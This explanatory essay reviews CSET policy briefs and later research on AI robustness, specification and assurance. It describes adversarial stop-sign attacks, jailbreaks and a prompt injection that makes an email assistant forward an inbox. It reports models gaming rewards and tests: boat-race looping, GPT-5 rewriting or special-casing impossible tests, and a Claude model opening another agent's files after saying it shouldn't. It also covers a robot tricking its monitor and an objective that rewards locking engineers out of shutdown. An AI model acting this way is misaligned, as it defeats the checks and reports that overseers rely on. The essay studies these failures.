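| Black and white stickers | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

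The rates are high, but some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From five feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the American program gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "stop" 31%. Eykholt and colleagues also had full knowledge of both programs, and they cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the American program made the intended misreading 70% of the time and the German one 60%. The programs still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, which could be dangerous on a road.

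### Do laboratory attacks matter on the road?

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected to the cropping. A self-driving car needs a detector, which finds the sign in a street scene, draws a box around it and then labels it. It has little use for a program that labels close-up pictures of signs. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos from the sticker experiment. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

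Lu and colleagues think detectors are harder to fool because they place their boxes inaccurately, so the pattern may appear anywhere within the box and has to keep working as it shifts and changes size. The stop-sign programs also worked from pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have made them easier to confuse. An earlier paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), reports a failed attempt to fool YOLO with printed signs. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

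*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) countered the claim that object detectors were safe with a demonstration on a stop sign. With a poster or stickers on the sign, the detector YOLO v2 missed it in more than 85% of the frames of a video recorded in a laboratory. In early tests, harmless-looking stickers also made a detector report objects that weren't there. However, the laboratory video doesn't show what a car would do.

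The explainers left out most of this dispute. Arnold and Toner write that researchers got state-of-the-art vision systems to ignore stop signs with a few small stickers. This description fits the detector experiment better than the one by Eykholt and colleagues, in which the programs misclassified the sign rather than missing it. Lohn describes a stop sign being misread as a 45 mph sign and calls the attack "possible and easy to perform". The stickers are easy to apply, but designing them took knowledge of the program and photographs from many positions. An official who read either account could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that anyone with a few stickers could fool a car in traffic.

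Attackers may have simpler options than fooling a model. For example, someone who can put stickers on a stop sign can also steal it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many adversarial threats do not justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or because better defences exist outside machine learning. In a report on attacks against military AI, RAND similarly advises the Defense Department to judge such attacks by whether an enemy could carry them out and what effect they would have. RAND adds that combining data from several kinds of sensor reduces the risk.

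Lohn largely agrees about the stop sign. A misread sign does damage only if the car then drives into a busy crossing, and a well-designed car would have other reasons to stop. It might factor in that crossings usually have stop signs, detect other cars stopping, or detect traffic with its lasers. But he opens *Hacking AI* with an attack that affected a whole car. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent published a video of a Tesla veering because of an attack on one of its machine learning components. Lohn says the cause was a small sticker on the road. Tencent arranged the demonstration itself, so the video shows that such an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed.

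The laboratory work is also relevant to failures that involve no attacker. *Adversarial Examples are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, connects these attacks with the ordinary mistakes programs make on noisy pictures. On this view, a program that can be fooled by a tiny change probably also makes mistakes on natural pictures that differ slightly from its training data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) treats rare events and attacks as two parts of robustness, and uses stop signs as an example of a basic object with many unusual forms. Natural failures are probably the better reason for a road safety official to care about the experiments, because far more cars will encounter an odd-looking sign than an attacker.

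### Why a patch rarely works

Lohn warns against concentrating on adversarial examples alone, although cases such as altered stop signs get much of the attention. He sorts attacks by which standard aim of computer security they undermine. Attacks on integrity cause errors, attacks on confidentiality reveal secrets, and attacks on availability slow a system down or stop it. He explains five attacks on integrity or confidentiality.

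| Attack | What the attacker does | Lohn's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants misleading patterns in the training data | Releases harmless code that resembles a later virus, so that an antivirus program learns to trust both |
| Evasion | Alters an input to the finished model | Turns Healy Hall into a triceratops |
| Model extraction | Records enough questions and answers to build a copy | Copies a model in order to plan other attacks on it |
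| Membership inference | Uses the model's confidence to tell whose data it learned from | Learns that a patient's medical record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | Adjusts a random picture until the model gives it a chosen label | Reconstructs a person's face from a name |

Programmers can often repair ordinary software by replacing the faulty lines. A machine learning model has no such lines, since its weaknesses come from the many parameters adjusted in training. Lohn compares the problem to a flaw in hardware. Retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack, and a defence may stop only the attack its designers had in mind. For example, a defence against attackers who limit the average change per pixel may fail against attackers who limit the largest change to any pixel. Remedies can also conflict, since freezing a model prevents further poisoning but gives attackers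 a fixed target for evasion.

He therefore advises officials to assume that attackers will get past some of the machine learning components, and to build the larger system to cope when they do, with spare components, more than one source of information for important decisions, and, where possible, a person who can step in. This advice is more reliable than his remark about how easy the stop-sign attack is, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. However, the backup needs to be of a different kind, because one doctored picture can fool several image-recognition programs. A second camera program therefore offers less protection than a radar.

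One of Lohn's examples blurs the difference between an attack and a mistake. To show that text systems can be manipulated, he describes how Twitter's software flagged a tweet about "strong AI" as misleading information about COVID-19. The tweet contained the words "oxygen" and "frequency", but nobody seems to have been trying to trick the software. The case shows how crude the software was, but it is poor evidence of hacking. An official who mistook it for hacking might look for an intruder instead of calling for better testing.

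### What robustness costs

In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a December 2021 CSET brief, Hoffman explains that making a model more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In his example, a program learns to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stand in snow. An attacker can make it mistake a husky for a wolf by adding a snow-like pattern to the picture. A developer can train the program to ignore snow, but without that useful clue it may get more ordinary pictures wrong.

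Hoffman illustrates the choice between accuracy and robustness with invented numbers for two versions of a self-driving car. The accurate version crashes once in a million miles, while the robust version is harder to fool but crashes once in a hundred thousand miles because it ignores reflections of light that would help it in some weather. Over a billion miles, the accurate car would crash 1,000 times and the robust car 10,000 times. Even if the robust car resisted every attack, it would be safer only if attacks caused more than 9,000 extra crashes in the accurate one. Hoffman says a developer who thinks an attack unlikely might reasonably choose accuracy.

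That choice is harder to make for antivirus software, because its purpose is to stop attackers. Hoffman describes how a program might catch 99% of malicious files and still miss every one that an attacker has disguised well. He also reports that researchers got a malicious file past a commercial antivirus product by attaching a sequence of characters that the product strongly associated with harmless files. This is better evidence of practical danger than the stop signs, since an attacker controls the whole file, can try many times, and has an obvious motive. Hoffman also cites a February 2020 study that defeated 13 defences from work presented at leading conferences.

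His account simplifies what "accuracy" means. Ignoring snow makes the wolf program less accurate on pictures like those it learned from, in which snow is a good clue. It could make the program more accurate on a fairer collection, with huskies in snow and wolves on grass. The invented crash rates might also lead an official to think that robustness always reduces accuracy that much. Hoffman writes more cautiously that accuracy and robustness "may be" in fundamental conflict, and he explains in a footnote that robustness also covers unplanned changes in the data. The trade-off he describes concerns deliberate deception, so it would be a poor excuse for the maker of the skin-cancer app, who could have collected more photographs of dark skin without necessarily making the app worse for anyone else.

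### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

Most examples in these briefs involve programs that label their inputs. By 2026 the best-known robustness failures involved language models, which write text and increasingly carry out tasks. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to withhold, perhaps by presenting the request as part of a story. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for another person. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's email might follow an instruction in one message to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger.

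In *Unsolved ML safety problems* (October 2021), Hendrycks wrote that recent large-scale models were creating new safety problems, and he listed resistance to attack among the subjects that needed work. In March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* pointed out that both large language models and superhuman game-playing programs were vulnerable to attack. It questioned the common assumption that better models would become robust without special effort, and suggested that their performance under attack might continue to lag behind their average performance.

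Developers now train models to resist known tricks, check requests and answers with separate programs, and require a person's approval before some actions. These measures make attacks harder, but none guarantees that a model will withstand a new one. *Hacking AI* covers similar problems. A jailbreak is an evasion attack, and the contest between new tricks and new defences resembles the one Lohn described for images. A model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off similar to the one Hoffman described.

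Policymakers who read the 2021 briefs would have been less prepared for the form of the attacks. The Healy Hall picture suggests that an attacker needs mathematics and changes too small to see, whereas a jailbreak can be a paragraph of plain English. Lohn mentions that evasion need not be subtle, but his main example suggests that it must be. Prompt injection is further from anything in the briefs, because it exploits a model that reads instructions and information in the same stream of text. The harm may also be an action taken with the user's passwords and files, not just a wrong label.

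Lohn's advice to plan for a compromised component still applies to an email assistant, but it is harder to follow. A car can check a doubtful stop sign against its radar, while an email assistant often has only the text to go on when determining whether an instruction came from its user. Its developer therefore has to limit which files it can open and what it can send without approval.

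## Specification: doing what was asked instead of what was meant

A system can handle unusual inputs well and still do harm because its designers gave it a poor objective. In *Specification in Machine Learning*, a December 2021 CSET brief, Rudner and Toner explain that designers express the objective as a formula, called the objective function, which scores how well the system is doing. For a program that labels pictures, the score might be the share it mislabels, which training tries to reduce. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, which training tries to increase.

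The formula can include only what someone can measure or write down. A power company wants steady electricity from turbines that last for decades, but daily earnings are much easier to put into a formula. Earnings then serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Rudner and Toner point out that many of the tasks on which machine learning had advanced most had good proxies. For example, predicting the next word of a text had proved a powerful proxy for answering sensibly. They add in an endnote that this proxy is imperfect, since a program may predict racist language after words about a marginalised group.

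### Earnings against wear

Arnold and Toner base one of their stories on a poor proxy. A utility uses a program called OptiVolt2 to run its power stations. When electricity prices soar in a heat wave, the program keeps changing each plant's output to profit from local price differences. The company makes huge profits, but the program doesn't account for wear on the turbines. In the fifth week, dozens of them fail, and blackouts follow.

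The story contains no figures, but invented ones show how the program goes wrong.

| | Earnings per day | Cost of wear per day | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Overdrive | 14 | 20 | −6 |

A program that counts only earnings picks overdrive, because 14 is more than 10. The company then loses 6 a day when it could have made 9. Over five weeks, the accounts show earnings of 490 instead of 350, but the company loses 210 instead of making 315. Managers who watch only earnings will think the program is doing very well until the turbines break.

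Subtracting wear from earnings helps only if the estimate of wear is accurate enough. Overdrive looks better than normal running whenever its estimated wear is below 5 a day, so an engineer who puts it at 4 still gets the wrong decision. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the company's own losses. Customers bear much of the losses from a blackout, so a program that maximised the company's true profit could still take risks that the public would reject.

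### Side effects, loopholes and bad instructions

The wear on the turbines is a side effect that the objective left out. Damaging them does not raise OptiVolt2's score, and the system would avoid the damage if the objective penalised it enough. In reward hacking, by contrast, the system gets its score from the behaviour that defeats the purpose.

Arnold and Toner illustrate reward hacking with an imagined computer-chip factory. Its managers give a program called Optimizr broad goals instead of precise commands, and tell it to minimise "unplanned outages" on the packaging line for the quarter. The program sends instructions that overheat the factory's six lithography machines, each worth more than $100 million, and the company goes bankrupt. With no chips to pack, the packaging line never starts, so it can't have an unplanned outage. If good maintenance could cut outages from four a quarter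 to one, ruining the factory would still score better, with zero.

This story is harder to believe than the one about the turbines. Optimizr finds its plan by running thousands of simulations a minute, based on the plant's schematics and sensor data, yet the plan depends on a mechanical flaw that nobody knew about. If the simulations included the flaw, engineers checking the plan could have seen the simulated machines overheat. If they didn't, the program could not have predicted that its commands would destroy anything. Arnold and Toner hope that testing will catch most failures of this kind.

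Sometimes a system has no loophole and does what its owners clearly asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. Amazon trained a program to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using the résumés of people it had already hired. The program therefore looked for applicants who resembled past employees, most of whom were men, and gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers noticed the problem after several months. Rudner and Toner, who cite this case, say it is unclear how much Amazon relied on the tool.

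Their other main example is social media. Facebook and YouTube trained programs to keep people engaged, and the programs learned to recommend extremist material and disinformation because some users found it engaging. Rudner and Toner treat this as a specification problem because they assume the companies wanted engagement without radicalising anyone. If a company wanted engagement regardless of the harm, the formula matched its aim and the problem was the aim itself. Engineers can correct a formula that fails to express the company's aim, but managers or lawmakers would have to change the aim.

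### The boat that never finished

The best-known real case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play it by reinforcement learning. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% more on average than human players.

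Arnold and Toner shorten this to a boat that learned to set itself on fire to earn points. In OpenAI's account, the boat earned points by hitting targets, and the fires were a by-product that affected its score too little to matter.

Designers often add rewards along the way because a program learns slowly if it gets feedback only at the end. DeepMind (2020) used the boat to show that such rewards can change which strategy is best, unless they have a particular mathematical form. In that form, the total from the added rewards depends only on where the program starts and ends. If the boat gained a point for every metre towards the finish and lost one for every metre away from it, a full circle would earn nothing.

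Language models sometimes loop for reward too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports that, in the text version of DeepMind's grid tests, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares of a boat course to collect the same reward. Its hidden score, which measured real progress, was 12.66, while another model that completed laps scored 48.42. But GPT-5-mini also earned less of the visible reward (9.43 against 24.07), so its loop was poor play even by the faulty measure.

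Better rewards can prevent particular tricks, but *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a 2022 theory paper, suggests that they can't rule out every trick. In the paper, two reward functions are hackable if some change in behaviour raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. If a system can choose any mix of behaviours, two reward functions that rank behaviour differently are always hackable unless one of them gives everything the same score. Safe pairs exist when the choice of behaviour is limited. The result also doesn't show whether training would find the loophole.

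### King Midas and the employee

Rudner and Toner introduce specification with three stories borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that this would include his food and his family. Rudner and Toner also draw on what economists call principal–agent problems, in which one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who may misunderstand it or have different incentives.

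These comparisons suggest different dangers. Midas got exactly what he asked for, so the problem was the wish itself. An employee has his own interests and may hide what he is doing. The brief's machines resemble the genie, while its animal and human examples are closer to the employee. A captive dolphin in Mississippi, which got fish for bringing rubbish to its handler, hid the rubbish and tore off small pieces to earn more fish. Staff sit through the annual training session their managers require and mostly ignore it. The brief doesn't discuss whether a machine could come to resemble the employee.

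The brief gives officials a useful way to locate a failure by separating three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer writes down, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. Suppose a robot has to move a mug quickly without breaking anything. Its designer might write a formula that penalises slowness and rewards keeping a distance from other objects. If the robot then smashes the mug, an investigator can compare its behaviour with the formula and the formula with the designer's wishes. The brief's diagram doesn't make clear that a robot that departs from a sound formula may have a robustness problem rather than a specification problem.

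Rudner and Toner leave engineers to deal with crude tricks, such as simulated robots exploiting software bugs, because tests usually expose them. They worry more about harm that appears slowly or only after a system is in wide use. They advise asking what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour that objective could encourage. An official who asked this about OptiVolt2 might well think of overworked turbines, but few would guess that Optimizr could destroy its own factory. The questions therefore help most with failures that someone can already imagine.

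The brief calls for research into worst cases and human supervision, but it doesn't propose a budget, an agency or a rule. It concludes that machine learning will suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings" until research makes much more progress. Less than a year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the public could use for almost any task involving text.

### Learning the objective from people

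The remedy proposed at the time was to let the system learn its objective from people, an approach called reward learning. It was one of three areas of safety research that CSET chose to map in February 2022. In the version that uses human feedback, people pick the better of two attempts at a task. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score highly on the reward model. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of these comparisons, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip.

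They also explain two related methods. A system can copy human demonstrations, as a self-driving car does when it imitates drivers, but this limits it to what people can show it. In inverse reward design, the system treats its written objective as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a complete statement of it. For example, if a robot's designer wrote instructions for grass and dirt but never thought of lava, the robot would be cautious around lava.

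*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out two assumptions behind learning a reward from feedback. The first is that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and the second is that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. Most people can recognise a backflip they couldn't perform, but they would struggle to judge a long computer program or a plan for a national power grid. The paper proposes that systems trained this way could help people evaluate the next ones, without claiming that this will certainly work.

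Rudner and Toner say that the existing methods were often too costly or difficult to use and gave no guarantees. They don't mention a more basic weakness: the system may learn to win the judge's approval without doing the task. Five months earlier, Arnold and Toner had described a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding. They cite an OpenAI post about learning from human preferences, so the robot was being trained with the proposed remedy when it learned the trick.

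Reward models have the same weakness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models on pairs of answers, one genuine and one altered to exploit the scoring. On average, the models scored the genuine answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, depending on the model. On one type of trick, one model did so only 21.4% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Developers now widely use human feedback to train chatbots, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* cites the chatbots' tendency to flatter users as a sign that the problem persists.

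### Tests that no honest program can pass

Feedback can also come from automatic tests, which are cheaper than people and common in programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models cheat on them. It took ordinary programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. A program that followed the instructions would fail, so a model could pass only by cheating. The models could read and edit the tests but were told not to change them, and they could submit up to ten attempts.

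GPT-5's results depended heavily on the task and the wording of the instructions. SWE-bench tasks are repairs to real software projects, while LiveCodeBench tasks are shorter programming problems. The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

| Tasks | Altered tests | Instructions | GPT-5 cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One answer changed | Strict | 76% |
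| SWE-bench | Conflicting test added | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting test added | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting test added | Strict, with a way to call for human help | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | One answer changed | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting test added | Looser | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting test added | Strict | 1% |

Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the models worse at the ordinary tasks.

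Arnold and Toner wrote that a machine learning system can only follow the rules it is given. In these experiments the written rule was right, and GPT-5 usually followed it in the shorter problems when the wording was strict. Misunderstanding the rule is therefore unlikely to explain most of the cheating, and training that rewards passing tests is a more plausible cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a different benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a version with extra reinforcement learning, though this is only one family of models.

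The rates come from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they can't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the wider evidence on reward hacking, which shows that models can do it but leaves uncertain how readily they would under natural conditions. Newer models still cheat in tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, which plants ready-made answers where a model can find them. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes a Claude model that had failed seven times to design a protein. The model found another agent's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

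### How close this came to the alignment problem

Alignment researchers ask how to create agents that behave as their users intend, as a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues puts it. Rudner and Toner describe nearly the same goal when they say that a system's behaviour should match its ideal specification. They use the word "aligned" but never mention an alignment problem. Vishal Maini of DeepMind co-wrote the 2018 paper and gave feedback on Rudner and Toner's brief, so the resemblance is unsurprising.

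The 2018 paper, however, is about more capable systems, and its authors hope for methods that would still work on agents that outperform people in many fields. It warns that a poor objective can give an agent reasons to prevent people from turning it off, to disable monitoring and to cheat when nobody is watching.

Such an incentive could come from the score itself, as in DeepMind's off-switch test. If an engineer forces OptiVolt2 back to normal running, its daily score falls from 14 to 10. A program that could foresee this and lock the engineer out would gain 4 points a day. It would need enough knowledge of the plant and its staff to predict the interruption, the ability to plan several steps ahead, and some means of preventing the interruption, but it wouldn't need a survival instinct or any dislike of engineers.

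The brief contains only part of this argument. Rudner and Toner expect more advanced systems to take on more complex tasks, but they don't discuss a single system that could do most kinds of human work. They mention long sequences of decisions only as something that is hard for machines to learn. Leike and colleagues, by contrast, list a longer planning horizon as one way to improve an agent's performance, and warn that better performance can bring more surprising behaviour. The brief credits inverse reward design with "correction-seeking behavior", but it doesn't explain why a system might avoid correction or give an example of one that does. Arnold and Toner say in one sentence that a system might resist control, but they don't connect this with a badly chosen objective.

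Rudner and Toner expected that people would often detect specification failures quickly in simple applications, and that the damage from the rest would probably be limited. Their expectation is reassuring only if someone who notices a bad objective can also change it. That was a fair assumption about the systems of 2021, but their brief gave officials no reason to ask when it might stop being true.

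## Assurance: testing, understanding and supervising a system

People can correct a bad objective only if they discover it and can still stop the system. CSET's briefs placed both tasks under assurance, which covered four kinds of work. Engineers test a system before anyone relies on it. Researchers study why it acts as it does (interpretability). Developers try to make the confidence level it gives for each answer accurate (calibration). Operators supervise it in use and step in when it goes wrong.

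### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Arnold and Toner explain that engineers could test many older automated systems exhaustively, or show mathematically that they would stay within reasonable bounds. A controller with 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, and a computer can try them all. But the number of possible grey pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, is 2,467 digits long. Companies therefore often check a small sample of a model's decisions. Arnold and Toner write that sampling might show that a system behaves acceptably on average, but gives no confidence about extreme cases.

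They give no figures, but a short calculation shows how much a sample leaves open. Suppose a system passes *n* tests without a single failure. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result by setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

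After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 decisions. At a million decisions a day, that means up to 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show it. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the developer draws test cases at random from the situations in which the system will be used, and recognises a failure when one occurs. In Arnold and Toner's ambulance story, the hospital routing software, Routr, goes wrong on 1 January. If its developer had drawn 10,000 test cases evenly from the whole year, about 27 would have come from that date and could have exposed the fault. Test cases drawn only from November and December couldn't have exposed it, however many the developer ran.

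### Testing in order to deploy faster

Defence specialists wanted better testing partly so that AI systems could be deployed faster. In October 2020 Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz published *Building Trust Through Testing*, a report on how the Pentagon should test machine learning. Flournoy had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, and Haines had been deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. They argued that strong testing would speed up deployment by increasing trust in the systems.

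The report lists brittle models, a lack of suitable data and the difficulty of fitting AI into complex systems among the Pentagon's problems. It recommends research with industry and universities, a body within the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate testing, and a testing framework based on a system's risk. CSET's *Defense Department must modernize to support artificial intelligence development* describes the launch discussion, which Danzig moderated. Flournoy warned that "the adversary gets a vote" and called for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams can find rare faults that random tests would probably miss, but because they deliberately look for faults, their results don't show how often a system fails in ordinary use.

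Another speaker, Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, said autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range. Chefitz pointed to the private sector's use of simulation. A simulator can run millions of tests cheaply, but its builders decide which situations it contains, so it may leave out the same rare events as the original tests.

Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said people in the department feared that testing would become a "bottleneck", according to FedScoop's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively* (2020). The article also describes a report's proposal that Congress give the department new budget powers to buy testing tools. Doubleday's *Pentagon tech advisers to deliver recommendations on how the military can test* (2020) says the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the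 Pentagon, was also preparing recommendations on testing, a key hurdle to fielding AI quickly.

The promise of faster deployment probably made commanders more willing to support testing, but it could also encourage officials to treat testing as a formality. A good test programme will sometimes reduce trust in a system, and it protects people only if officials are willing to reject or delay a system that performs badly. Arnold and Toner, who also wanted a national testbed, emphasised protecting people more.

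### Looking inside a model

If engineers knew why a model acts as it does, they could predict its behaviour in situations they hadn't tested and explain a failure afterwards. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward treats both as ways interpretability can provide assurance.

Rudner and Toner introduced the subject to officials in their March 2021 brief, *Interpretability in Machine Learning*. They start with two systems that people can understand. The first is a simple autopilot that follows rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it", so an investigator can trace which rule led to which action. The second is a linear model that predicts a person's salary by multiplying age by one number and years of schooling by another, then adding the results. They write that if the number for age is much higher, age is more important in the model's prediction.

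That rule of thumb can mislead, even for a model with two parameters. Suppose the model adds $500 to its prediction for each year of age and $2,000 for each year of schooling. Schooling has the larger parameter, but a 40-year difference in age changes the prediction by $20,000, while an eight-year difference in schooling changes it by $16,000.

Deep neural networks have millions or billions of interacting parameters. Rudner and Toner object to calling these networks "black boxes", because researchers can look at every parameter and understand the mathematics. Researchers struggle instead to connect the numbers with ideas that matter to people, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog. This correction is useful because an official who imagines a sealed box might wrongly think that forcing a company to open it would solve the problem.

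Rudner and Toner describe two tools that help a little. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the model's answer. In their examples, the model recognises a dog from the dog itself but recognises a sailboat partly from the sea around it. That is a good reason to test the model on a sailboat in a car park, but the map can't show what the model would answer there. The other tool produces pictures of what different parts of a network respond to, from lines in the early layers to whole objects in the later ones. Rudner and Toner say these pictures don't help an operator judge whether the system is accurate, fair or reliable.

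Rudner and Toner also explained why interpretability should matter to officials. A rejected job applicant may sue for discrimination, a bank customer may ask about a low credit limit, and a soldier may have to justify an action before a court-martial. In each case, the legal or institutional process depends on someone being able to explain the decision. Rudner and Toner didn't know when, or even if, anyone would be able to deploy truly interpretable deep networks. Until then, they suggested, the best option might be to use simpler models wherever possible.

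For this advice they cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match a complicated model in every case. If it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches nine times in ten misleads people the tenth time, and they can't tell when. She also argues that a simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of past convictions.

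Her argument is strongest for decisions such as bail or credit, and an official buying software for these decisions can reasonably ask whether the supplier tried a simple model first. It is harder to apply to photographs and free text, where one pixel or word means little without the others. Most of the progress that made policymakers interested in AI came from those areas, and no simple model can replace a chatbot.

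### Knowing when an answer may be wrong

An opaque model can still be useful if it reliably indicates when its answers are uncertain. CSET added this subject to the series in 2024, after ChatGPT made language models familiar. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, a one-page summary of the new brief, explains that a model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Out of 1,000 answers given with 80% confidence, about 800 should be right, and if only 600 are, the model is overconfident. The program that labeled Lohn's altered picture of Healy Hall a triceratops with 99.9% confidence was extremely overconfident.

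A model that is well calibrated on average can still mislead particular users. In the earlier calculation, the skin-cancer app was right 94.3% of the time in its developer's tests. If it had claimed 94% confidence for every photograph, it would have passed a calibration test almost perfectly. But users with dark skin would have seen the same 94% and gotten a right answer only 60% of the time. CSET therefore wants models to estimate their uncertainty correctly on unfamiliar inputs as well. It describes four methods, none of which does this reliably.

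| Method | How it estimates uncertainty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic methods | Train a model to be unsure about selected kinds of unfamiliar data | Unreliable across all the kinds of data it might meet |
| Ensembles | Compare the predictions of several models | Can need a lot of computing, and offer no mathematical guarantee |
| Conformal prediction | Gives a range of answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate | The guarantee rests on assumptions that rarely hold in practice |
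| Bayesian inference | Uses probability theory to express how unsure the model is | Hard to use with most large neural networks |

CSET describes this research as especially new for large language models. The 2024 brief filled a gap for officials, since a chatbot can state a guess as confidently as a fact.

### The robot in the smoke

Operators may trust a system too much even when they can see that something is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Routr, for example, keeps hospital beds free through November and December, then starts sending patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, and some patients die in ambulances stuck outside the hospitals. One dispatcher tells investigators that "we just figured the AI knew what it was doing", since Routr's strange decisions had always turned out well before.

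The dispatcher's reasoning is defensible. If Routr had made 100 decisions that looked odd and 98 had turned out well, a dispatcher who overruled them all would have made things worse 98 times. The dispatchers needed some sign that this pattern was different from the earlier ones. A well-calibrated confidence score could have given one, but such scores are least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

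Arnold and Toner write that people have documented this kind of trust "again and again in the real world". One work they cite, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) by Robinette, Li and colleagues, reports a staged experiment, which Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* also describes. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them the study's purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read an article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had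 entered through.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 it had just guided badly. The small sample makes this result less precise than it looks. By the formula for clean tests, 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as 79%, though that would still be most people. The robot's advice was also not obviously bad, since the hallway they had come in through was smoky. Some of the smaller follow-up studies are better evidence of excessive trust. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants still didn't leave the way they had come.

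The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* gives other possible explanations: the volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. Simulations had given a different result. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people tried to get through a virtual maze and chose whether to let a robot guide them. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Such simulations may therefore not predict how people will behave in a realistic emergency.

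### What a human in the loop can catch

Many policies promise to keep "a human in the loop". Danzig doubted that this would help much, and arithmetic supports him. If a system makes a million decisions a day and gets 300 of them wrong, someone who checks one decision a minute for eight hours would see 480 decisions and, on average, find an error about once every seven working days. People struggle to stay alert for something so rare. Checking every decision at that rate would take more than 2,000 people.

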